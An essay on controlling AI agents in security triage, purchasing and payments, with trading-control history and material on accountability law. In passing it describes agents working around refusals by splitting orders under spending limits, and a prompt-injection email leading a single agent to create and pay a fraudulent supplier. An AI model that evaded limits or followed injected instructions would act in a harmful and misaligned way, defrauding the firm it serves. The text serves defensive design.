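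*Carbon Filter* (2024), an older and narrower method, did much better on its own data. It groups similar typed commands and filters out the groups that look harmless. Its developers, who already had it in use with customers, found that it removed 82% of false alerts while misjudging at most 0.1% of malicious ones. The data differ too much for a direct comparison, but repetitive alerts are plausibly the easiest to close safely. Results from working security centres are scarce, and Ndichu and colleagues found them in only a small part of the 87 studies at the core of their survey.

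Analysts also close alerts about real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a centre where analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review, and any alert they don't have time to review triggers a response. As analysts go from reviewing 12% of alerts to all of them, false alarms that lead to a response fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks the centre acts on also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. These results are calculated from assumed numbers, but they show why the security firm should compare its software with its own analysts, whose miss rate it may never have measured.

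### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the firm's software closes all but a handful of the day's 19,000 alerts. An analyst re-examines 300 closed alerts, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If a share *p* of the closures is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − *p*)^300

If the true error rate were about 1%, the chance of drawing a sample with no errors would be 5%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 19,000 closures a day, that still allows up to about 190 wrong closures daily.

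For small error rates, the number of clean checks needed is roughly 3/*p*. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, or 100 hours at two minutes each, and that bound still allows up to 19 wrong closures a day. The firm could spread the checks over ten days, at 300 a day, provided that neither the software nor the attackers change much during that time. If the analyst would recognise only half of the wrong closures, which is optimistic given how people perform on approval prompts, both bounds double.

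A more basic problem is that attacks are too rare for random samples to establish that the software catches them. If the software closed every alert unread, it would make about two mistakes a day, and a random sample of 300 alerts would miss both on 97 days out of 100. The analyst could report clean samples for weeks while the software did no useful work. Random samples are good at finding common errors, such as an agent that misreads every alert of a certain type.

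### Looking where the attacks might be

The firm has two other ways of checking closed alerts.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | The share of closures that were wrong | Rare attacks |
| Sample weighted towards risk | Errors where the damage would be greatest | Attacks that look ordinary |
| Planted test alerts | The share of staged attacks that the software closes | Attacks that nobody thought to stage |

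**Weighted samples.** Suppose 1,000 of the closed alerts involve payments or administrators' accounts and 18,000 do not. The analyst could check 200 of the first group and 100 of the second. Each error in the first group then stands for five, and each error in the second for 180, so the estimated number of wrong closures is

*E* = 5*a* + 180*b*

where *a* and *b* are the errors found in the two groups. The firm gets a closer look at the alerts that could cost the most, in exchange for a rougher estimate of the total.

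Letting software close alerts works only if the firm knows which alerts are risky. *CT0* (2026) describes a test in which a cybersecurity model ranked groups of alerts, with enough reviewing time for a quarter of them. The model's choices included 6.0% of the attack-related groups, compared with about 25% for random selection and 42.4% for a simple ranking by count. The model saw only the type of each alert and a rough count, which may explain its poor result. Reviewing some randomly chosen alerts as well guards against a poor ranking.

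**Planted alerts.** The firm can also stage harmless attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts the software closes, much as Brackwell could test its clerks with fake invoices. If the software closes 3 of 100, its true miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably between 1% and 9%.

A convincing way to test the software is to carry out suspicious actions on a test account, so that the surrounding evidence exists. If someone simply inserts a fake alert, the agent will search for related activity and find nothing. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied usually closed alerts in that situation, so the test would measure how the software handles missing records. The testers should also tell whoever can isolate computers that a test is under way.

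### Widening authority in stages

A company can take a gradual approach instead of choosing between checking everything and checking a sample. Utah is trying this in medicine, where an AI from Nolla Health can now prescribe acne treatment to new patients. Bruce (2026) reports three stages of physician review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ABC News gives Nolla Health's description of them in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

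1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

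Nolla can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events, and gets the state's written approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and limits Nolla to the services in its proposal, so the AI could not start prescribing for other conditions even if it succeeded with acne.

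The patient numbers are small for judging how rare serious adverse events are. Even 500 patients without one would only put the rate below about 0.6%, which may be enough for acne cream.

How often an AI agrees with doctors also depends on which doctors review its decisions. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that the figure rose to 97% after a second doctor's review. The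 AI would therefore meet Nolla's 95% target only after the second review.

The security firm could follow a similar sequence. Its software would first recommend closures, then close alerts that an analyst rechecks the next day, and finally close alerts with only a sample rechecked. In the first stage, analysts should record their own decisions before they see the software's, because otherwise high agreement may only mean that they are following its recommendations.

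Counting cases as Utah does would not work, however. If 0.01% of alerts relate to attacks, 500 alerts have only a 5% chance of including an attack, so the software could pass every stage without being tested on one. The firm would need to set a minimum number of planted attacks for each stage. A Nolla patient with a rash can also message a doctor, but the firm has no similar warning when an alert is wrongly closed.

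The firm can widen the software's authority for one type of alert at a time, and return it to an earlier stage when the firm changes the model. Routine notices that a virus scanner has updated itself could reach the last stage quickly. The alert about the seal supplier's new bank account should probably always go to a person, who can phone the supplier to check.

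## Whether losses can be stopped before they grow

Suppose a faulty software update makes Brackwell's payment agent pay UK suppliers for invoices it has already paid. It sends 50 wrong payments a minute, each for £400, and each still passes the three-way match. If staff take 45 minutes to notice, the agent will have wrongly paid out £900,000. A cap of £50,000 an hour would stop it after two and a half minutes.

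The cap works even if nobody foresees the faulty update. Some bad payments will get through whichever kind of review Brackwell uses, and a cap limits the resulting losses.

An hourly cap is much weaker if nobody is watching. If the agent fails at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff find out at 6 a.m. on Monday, up to £3 million can leave over the 60 hours. If a company allows at most *C* in any period of length *T*, and takes time *D* to notice a fault, it can lose at most

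*C* × ⌈*D* / *T*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Adding a daily cap of £80,000 would reduce the worst case for that weekend to £240,000.

### Limits by agent, supplier and period

The Leeds workshop lets its ordering agent place orders of up to £500 without asking the manager. To buy £9,800 of bearings, the agent can place 20 orders of £490, none of which needs the manager's approval. It can do this without being dishonest. In the FORGE tests, agents often found another way to finish a task after a refusal, and splitting a large order is an obvious way around a limit on order size.

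Cumulative limits catch the split, but each one covers only some ways of splitting.

| How the agent splits the £9,800 | A limit that catches it | What goes through first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 orders to one supplier in a day | £2,000 a week for each supplier | 4 orders, £1,960 |
| Four orders to each of five suppliers in a week | £5,000 a week for each agent | 10 orders, £4,900 |
| Two orders a week to one supplier for ten weeks | £6,000 in any 13 weeks for each type of part | 12 orders, £5,880 |

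The next order in each case would go to the manager, who might well approve it. The workshop may really need the bearings.

Limits on the number of transactions are useful too, because hundreds of mistaken orders for a £2 washer could take a long time to reach a limit on value. *Velocity controls*, product documentation from the bank Cross River, describes cards with both kinds of limit, set over periods from a day to the card's lifetime.

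Daily limits on cards from the payment company Stripe reset at midnight UTC, according to its *Spending controls* documentation. An agent could therefore spend a whole day's allowance at 11:55 p.m. and another ten minutes later. A rolling limit, which covers the previous 24 hours, would prevent this.

Cumulative limits depend on a record of earlier actions, as FORGE's rules do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system on coding tasks that involved no money. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a harmless report, but not after copying confidential data into it. Across two sets of tasks, the system blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other.

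### Two agents, one budget

Suppose two agents share a budget with £5,000 left. Both check the balance at the same moment, and each then spends £4,000. Together they have spent £8,000, although each order was within the balance the agent saw.

Brackwell can prevent this by reserving the money before the action.

1. The first agent asks to spend £4,000. The budget software checks the balance and sets £4,000 aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt.
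2. The second agent asks to spend £4,000. Only £1,000 is available, so the software refuses or asks a person.
3. If the first order goes through, the reservation becomes spending. If it fails, the £4,000 returns to the budget.

Brackwell can still overspend if a bank doesn't reply, the software returns the money to the budget after five minutes, and the payment then goes through. Keeping the money reserved until the bank confirms what happened is safer, although a forgotten reservation may then block legitimate orders.

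Some real products track spending with a short delay. Stripe warns that its card totals may lag behind actual spending by up to 30 seconds. At 50 payments a minute, the agent could send another 25 payments, worth £10,000, after reaching its cap. Brackwell could allow for that by setting the cap at £40,000.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires EU firms that trade by algorithm to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it, without waiting to see whether anyone accepts it.

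### Stopping and restarting

A company can also stop an agent when it acts at an unusual rate. Brackwell's 3,000 monthly invoices come to about 19 an hour in a normal working day. If the gateway stops the payment agent after 60 payments in an hour, the faulty update triggers the stop after 72 seconds, when the agent has paid out £24,000. The same limit would interrupt a legitimate run of 200 payments at the end of the month, so Brackwell would need a higher limit for those days. It also wouldn't catch an agent that overpays one invoice a day.

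The EU trading rules require a stop of this kind. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring software must also alert staff within five seconds of a problem. In five seconds, Brackwell's faulty agent would have sent about four payments.

Delaying payments can also prevent losses. If Brackwell held every payment for two hours before sending it to the bank, all £900,000 would still be in the queue when staff noticed the fault after 45 minutes, and they could cancel it. The delay helps little on a Sunday if nobody looks at the queue, so software should compare the queue's total with a normal day's and alert staff if it is unusually high. Urgent payments would need a faster route, which fraudsters would try to use.

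In an emergency, staff must be able to shut an agent down without its cooperation. The gateway should refuse its requests, the payment queue should freeze, and banks and suppliers should cancel its credentials. Under the EU rules, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each one. If Brackwell's records showed which agent was behind each transaction, it could stop its payment agent and leave the ordering agent running. Trading firms must also plan for an orderly shutdown and test the plan every year. Brackwell's plan would have to cover suppliers due to be paid on the afternoon of the shutdown.

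Many people should be able to stop the agent but few should be able to restart it, because an unnecessary stop makes some payments late, while a premature restart lets the losses continue. The agent should not be able to lift the stop, and the employee who runs it should need agreement from someone outside the team. Similarly, under the EU rules, a trader who wants to send an order that the checks have blocked needs the firm's risk managers to verify the exception and a designated person to authorise it, for that trade only. Brackwell could also restart the agent with a cap of £5,000 an hour until somebody has confirmed the repair.

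### Compulsory checks in electronic trading

Electronic trading has required authorisation by rule for longer than any other field. Brokers once let some customers send orders straight to a stock exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this "naked" access with its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that checks have to come before the trade because a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could place $720 million of orders if nobody noticed for two minutes.

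The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) contains the rule's text. Its main requirements are as follows.

1. *Cumulative limits.* The broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit.
2. *Error checks.* They must reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
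3. *Control.* The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but not the financial limits.
4. *Review.* The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to do this and lets each broker choose the numbers. The requirement of control would make sense at Brackwell too. A company that sells purchasing agents shouldn't set their spending limits, and an agent shouldn't be able to change its own.

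### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning, a year after it became subject to the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the failure happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

1. Knight had a feature called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter told it to stop once the small orders had filled the original. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
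2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its eight order servers. The new code used the same switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
3. On 1 August, beginning at about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
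4. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and, without the counter, went on sending small orders after it had filled the originals.
5. While trading continued, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

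Several ordinary controls were missing.

| What Knight lacked | What happened | The equivalent for Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | 212 orders became millions | Compare payments sent with invoices approved |
| A link between its limits and its order system | An account with a $2 million limit kept filling up | Have the gateway refuse payments over the cap |
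| Automatic warnings about its total exposure | Staff relied on a screen that lagged and did not show the limits | Send an alert that gives both the total and the limit |
| Guidance on when to disconnect | Staff attempted repairs while the system traded | Shut the agent down first, then look for the cause |
| A second check on new code | Nobody noticed the missed server | Have a second person confirm every update |

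Failing to link the limit was probably the most expensive omission. If the unwanted positions built up at a steady pace, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the trading within about a second.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Five months later, its chief executive signed a defective certificate under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

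Knight's failure shows that a firm can be legally required to have a limit, and can have one on paper, without any software enforcing it. Knight lacked controls that the rule required, so its failure provides little evidence of how well those controls work.

### Limits that were too loose

Citigroup's London trading business had limits that worked, but they did not cover enough. In May 2022, a trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's financial regulators, the order set off 711 warnings. Of these, 65 were hard blocks that the trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which appeared in a pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could dismiss them without reading them all.

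According to the FCA, the controls stopped $255 billion of the order and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. A hard block on the order's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk already had, would have stopped the whole order.

The monitoring teams did not stop the order either. One team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts. Another team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader spotted the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. The algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, which had much the same effect as a payment delay, so by then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm.

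US brokers still make related mistakes. FINRA, which oversees them, lists several in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), including limits set at unreasonable levels, temporary increases that brokers never reversed, order types left out of the checks, and separate control systems whose totals nobody added together. FINRA doesn't say how common these faults are. It recommends that staff record why they released an order caught by a soft block, and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

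### What carries over to purchasing and payments

The clearest lesson for Brackwell is that the final cap belongs at the last point before the money leaves. Knight had checks in the systems that received customers' orders, but the fault arose later, in the software that sent orders out. A cap inside Brackwell's ordering agent would likewise miss a fault in its payment software. The final cap should also add up payments from every agent.

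Payments are easier to protect than trades in one respect, because most invoices can wait two hours. In other respects they are harder.

Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, and its loss came to about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. Brackwell might recover a duplicate payment from an honest supplier, but it could lose everything it sent to a fraudster. Software can reject a share order that is far from the public market price, but nobody publishes a current price for a particular shaft seal, so Brackwell would have to compare quotes with what it paid last time.

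A broker's orders reach an exchange through a limited number of connections, but a cap on Brackwell's bank transfers would not cover anything an agent bought with a company card.

Knight's software also repeated one mechanical error and did not work around any limit. An AI agent might, for example by splitting an order into smaller ones, so the trading record is weaker evidence of how well limits perform against such agents.

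FINRA is cautious about agents. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to trading or payment systems. These suggestions are for brokers, and following them would leave Brackwell without a payment agent. But brokers have worked with automatic limits for 15 years, and their regulator apparently still isn't convinced that limits alone make agents safe.

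### When many companies' agents fail together

Brackwell's cap protects Brackwell, but it does much less for a bank or supplier that deals with hundreds of companies whose agents all run on the same model.

Suppose 100 companies use payment agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading invoices on any given day. If the faults are unrelated, about one company has a problem on a typical day. If all the agents share a model and misread the same invoices, all 100 companies have the problem at once, about one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but a bank that can investigate five cases a day could easily handle the unrelated faults and would need 20 days to work through the shared one. Even if every company had a £50,000 hourly cap, together they could lose £5 million in the first hour of a shared fault.

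A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FCA's review, describes two versions of this danger. An outage, security flaw or decline in quality at one model provider could affect every firm that depends on it. Firms that use similar models for similar work may also make the same choices and amplify market swings. Both are predictions, but Knight's error did affect other investors. In 37 stocks, the firm's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so others bought and sold at distorted prices.

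Fixed caps keep working when a flaw in one model affects many companies at once, because they don't depend on the model. A reviewer built on the same model might fail too. Banks could also limit the total a new account receives. If a fraudster found wording that tricked a widely used model, 100 companies might each send a modest sum to the same new account. Every payment would be within its sender's limits, and only the bank that holds the account could see the total.

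During an outage, Brackwell's staff would have to process about 150 invoices a day by hand. At two minutes each, that is five hours' work, which is manageable if somebody still knows how to do it. Switching to another company's model would be quicker if Brackwell had already tested its agents on it.

The size of the shared risk is hard to judge. Brackwell can find out which model its own agents use, but not necessarily which ones its suppliers and their banks use. According to A&O Shearman, regulators may also have limited information about this, and may not recognise a dangerous concentration until something has gone wrong.

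## Who answers when no person approved the action

A spending cap limits a loss, but somebody still has to explain it, pay for it and fix its cause. When Brackwell's clerks approved invoices one at a time, an auditor who found a bad payment could start with the clerk who approved it. If a rule allowed the payment, the auditor has to question the people who decided on the rule months earlier.

A haulier kept charging Brackwell a 12% fuel surcharge after diesel became cheaper. No employee approved the bills, and the payment agent followed a rule that was sensible when somebody wrote it. If Brackwell gave someone the job of checking that the rule still made sense, that person should answer for the payments.

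At least five jobs affect whether a rule authorises the right payments.

| Job | What the person answers for |
|---|---|
| Author | Whether the rule in the software matches what the company meant |
| Approver | Whether the company should accept the risks the rule creates |
| Owner | Whether the rule still suits current prices and suppliers |
| Record keeper | Whether the facts that the rule relies on are right |
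| Gateway operator | Whether the software really enforces the rule |

### Too many people to blame

Critics object that a signature on an invoice at least identifies one person, whereas five people can blame one another indefinitely. The author can say they wrote what the manager asked for, the approver can say they trusted the author's tests, and the owner can say they inherited the rule from someone who has left. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". He was writing about government, where so many officials often contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

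The person who approved an action may be the wrong one to hold responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A clerk who approves 200 escalated invoices a day and misses a fraudulent one fits that description fairly well.

Supporters of encoded policy reply that every rule can have a named owner. The owner of the surcharge rule can read, test, change or switch it off, whereas the clerk could not slow the flow of invoices. The owner has to be a person, because a department can't explain the thinking behind a past decision.

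Naming an owner for a rule works only if the owner has power over it. If a junior accountant is named as the owner of a rule that the finance director insists on keeping, the accountant will take the blame for a rule they can't change.

Losses can also come from the combination of two reasonable rules. Suppose purchasing's rule adds new suppliers to the approved list after a credit check, and finance's rule pays approved suppliers' small invoices before delivery. A fraudster with a clean credit record could then collect money for goods that never arrive. Each owner could defend their own rule, so Brackwell also needs someone who answers for the whole process from order to payment.

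### What the UK regulator expects

UK financial firms already have to name the people who answer for their systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the Senior Managers Regime gives named individuals responsibility for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. To hold a manager accountable when something goes wrong, the FCA has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager did not do what someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to do.

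The FCA published its guidance on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November 2026. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand the system's autonomy, its risks, and the controls it needs, both in normal operation and under stress. A bank therefore can't answer a regulator by blaming the agent's supplier, although it might recover money from the supplier under their contract.

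The guidance also covers customers who use their own agents. Albu reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA leaves firms to decide whether to accept payments that an agent has instructed, and asks them to consider what liabilities that could create.

According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), separate advice for consumers describes approving each transaction and setting limits in advance as alternatives. The regulator evidently accepts arrangements other than human approval of every payment.

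A month earlier, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) had collected examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, industry meetings and testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists the three areas they cover as the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarises the poor practice as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that more than 200 firms have failings and that lawyers expect enforcement, though lawyers who advise firms on AI have some interest in predicting it.

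Not everyone found the examples useful. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that they shed little light on what the regulator expects.

The main uncertainty is what "reasonable steps" means for a manager whose agents act without approval. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify this. No one who responded to the Mills Review wanted to change the accountability model itself, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The FCA has also consulted on whether one senior manager should hold a specific responsibility for AI, as Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* reports. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* expects most or all senior managers to have some AI oversight duties, which could bring back the problem of many hands unless their written responsibilities are very precise.

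Brackwell makes pumps, so the regime applies to its bank but not to Brackwell. A named owner with a written list of duties would still help Brackwell find out who should have acted.

### When two agents make a deal

Brackwell can choose which employee answers for a mistake, but whether the company has to pay depends on contract law. Suppose its AI ordering agent agrees with a supplier's AI sales agent to buy 60 motors for $27,000, and no person at either company reads the terms.

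Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The official comments treat the software as a tool and generally make its user responsible for the results. They also anticipate software that learns from experience and acts autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such software arrives.

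Section 14 removes only the excuse that no human took part. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake or fraud undoes the deal. Brackwell's internal limit of $10,000 probably wouldn't free it from the order for motors if the supplier couldn't have known about the limit. A signed mandate that the supplier can read is more useful here than a rule that exists only in Brackwell's software.

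The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. It lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out.

It also has an exception for surprises, under which one side can't rely on an action by the other side's system if two conditions are met.

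1. The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The side that wants to rely on it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If Brackwell's agent agreed to pay $41 each for 2,000 seals, a supplier whose price list shows $4.10 ought to realise that something had gone wrong, and Brackwell could resist the $82,000 bill. At $4.50 a seal, the supplier would probably have no reason to suspect a mistake, so Brackwell would have to pay.

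Singapore's highest court considered a surprise of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). The trades happened as follows.

1. B2C2, a trading firm, used software to buy and sell on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. A director of B2C2 had programmed it to demand a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when the market held too few orders to calculate a normal one.
2. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems left the market almost empty.
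3. Quoine's software wrongly concluded that some customers with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It automatically sold their bitcoin for ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price.
4. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that B2C2 could not keep the benefit of an obvious mistake. That argument depended on what B2C2 knew, but software made B2C2's trades, and software doesn't know anything. The majority therefore considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had expected that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. They found that he had not, and Quoine lost by four votes to one. The dissenting judge,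 Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

The majority's test suited these programs because they were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same trade. The test is harder to apply to an AI agent. An engineer at the model's developer has never heard of Brackwell, and the manager who asked the agent to keep seals in stock didn't choose the words it used to bargain. Perhaps the author of the purchasing rule comes closest, but the case doesn't settle that.

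If courts did look to the person who wrote the rule, notes about the rule could become evidence. Suppose a Brackwell buyer writes a rule that accepts any offer below 10 cents a seal and explains in the file that it "catches suppliers' pricing errors". A supplier that mistyped its price would have a much better argument than Quoine did.

Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

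### One agent with too many powers

Suppose Brackwell replaces its three agents with one that can read email, add suppliers, place orders, record deliveries and pay invoices. A fraudster sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them.

1. It adds the fraudster's company to the supplier list.
2. It orders $9,600 of pump coating, just under the $10,000 limit.
3. It records that the coating has arrived.
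4. It receives an invoice for $9,600, which matches the order and the delivery record.
5. It pays.

The three-way match passes because the same manipulated agent created two of the documents and the fraudster wrote the third. Segregation of duties is meant to prevent this, but it fails when a single agent has all these powers. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) likewise argues that the biggest risk from finance agents is their authority, not their tendency to make things up.

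Brackwell could divide the work so that no one identity can take a payment from start to finish.

| Identity | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-reading agent | Copy prices, dates and invoice numbers out of emails | Use the purchasing or banking systems |
| Ordering agent | Order from approved suppliers | Add suppliers, record deliveries or pay |
| Warehouse clerk | Record what arrived | Place orders or pay |
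| Supplier clerk | Add suppliers, and change bank details after phoning to confirm | Place orders or pay |
| Payment agent | Request payment of matched invoices | Change orders, deliveries or supplier records |

The fraudster could still email false information to the mail-reading agent, but for the fraud to succeed, the clerk would also have to accept a fake supplier and the warehouse would have to record a delivery of coating that never arrived.

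What each agent can access matters more than how many agents there are. If the ordering and payment agents share a password, they are effectively one identity. The division also fails if the payment agent obeys messages from the ordering agent, or if one administrator can reset both agents' credentials and act as either. Two agents built on the same model may also be misled by the same hidden instructions. I would therefore divide the most important duties between an agent and a person, or between an agent and fixed software, before relying on a division between two agents.

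US rules on financial controls allow this mixture. Since 1977, federal securities law has required public companies to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A manager who approves one invoice gives specific authorisation, and a written rule approving invoices under $10,000 is a natural example of general authorisation. The law also prohibits knowingly circumventing these controls, so a manager who told an agent to split a $24,000 order into three to keep each part under the limit could be breaking it.

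The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a requirement that management assess the controls over financial reporting every year. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign certifications, much as a broker's chief executive does under the Market Access Rule. At larger companies, outside auditors also give their own opinion on the controls. The expectation that companies segregate duties comes from the COSO framework, which most public companies use for the assessment, and isn't spelled out in the Act. Under COSO, a company too small to segregate duties should find another control, such as having the owner read every bank statement.

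Auditors can treat a fully automated check more leniently than one done by a person. The US auditing standard AS 2201 lets an auditor who has tested an automated check rely on the result in later years without repeating the whole test. The auditor must still confirm that the check hasn't changed and that the company controls who can alter and run the software. This rule suits a three-way match, but it would be hard to extend to a model reviewer, because the model's decisions can change when its developer updates it.

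### A record of each decision

Anyone investigating a payment needs to know what information the software had at the time. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports the FCA's view that a lack of explainability does not excuse a regulated firm's breach. The law firm HSF Kramer advises firms to keep evidence of how their senior managers took reasonable steps.

At Brackwell, the record of a payment to a foundry might look like this.

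```
Request:   pay the foundry $6,480 for invoice 3071
           from the payment agent, 9 October 2026, 10:42
Facts:     order, delivery record and invoice match
           account ends in 4415
           bank details changed 18 days ago
           source: supplier database, read at 10:42
Rule:      changed bank details, version 7
Result:    allowed
Mandate:   pay matched invoices under $10,000
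           signed by the finance director, 1 July 2026
Owner:     head of accounts payable
```

Brackwell must also keep the full text of version 7, because a version number is useless if nobody can find the rule it refers to. The agent's own explanation can go in the record as well, under a separate heading because it may be inaccurate.

On 30 October, the foundry complains that nobody has paid invoice 3071. Brackwell investigates.

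1. The foundry's real account ends in 0926, so the $6,480 went to somebody else.
2. The supplier database shows that a clerk changed the account on 21 September, after an email that appeared to come from the foundry.
3. Running version 7 again on the recorded facts gives the same answer. It holds payments for 14 days after a change of account, and 18 days had passed.
4. Version 6 would have stopped the payment, because it required a phone call to the supplier after any change. The head of accounts payable wrote version 7 to remove the call, and the finance director approved it on 3 August. Their stated reason was that 40 calls a month were delaying payments.

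The software worked correctly. The clerk has to explain why an email was enough to change an account, and the head of accounts payable and the finance director have to explain why they dropped the call. At $6 each, 40 calls would have cost $240 a month, so this one fraud cost as much as 27 months of calls. That doesn't prove the decision was careless, since they may have had good reason to think such frauds were rarer. The auditor can examine the reason they gave, which is in the record with both their names.

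Brackwell will probably still owe the foundry $6,480, though a US court might consider whose carelessness allowed the fraud. Brackwell's bank is likely to treat the transfer as authorised because Brackwell's own gateway sent it.

Other findings would have pointed to other people.

| What the investigation finds | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|
| The database gave the change as 200 days old when it was 18 | The person responsible for supplier records |
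| The rule said to hold the payment, but it went through | The gateway's operator |
| The director had approved a version that kept the phone call | The author, or whoever installed the wrong version |
| The bank shows a payment for which there is no record | Whoever controls access to the bank account |

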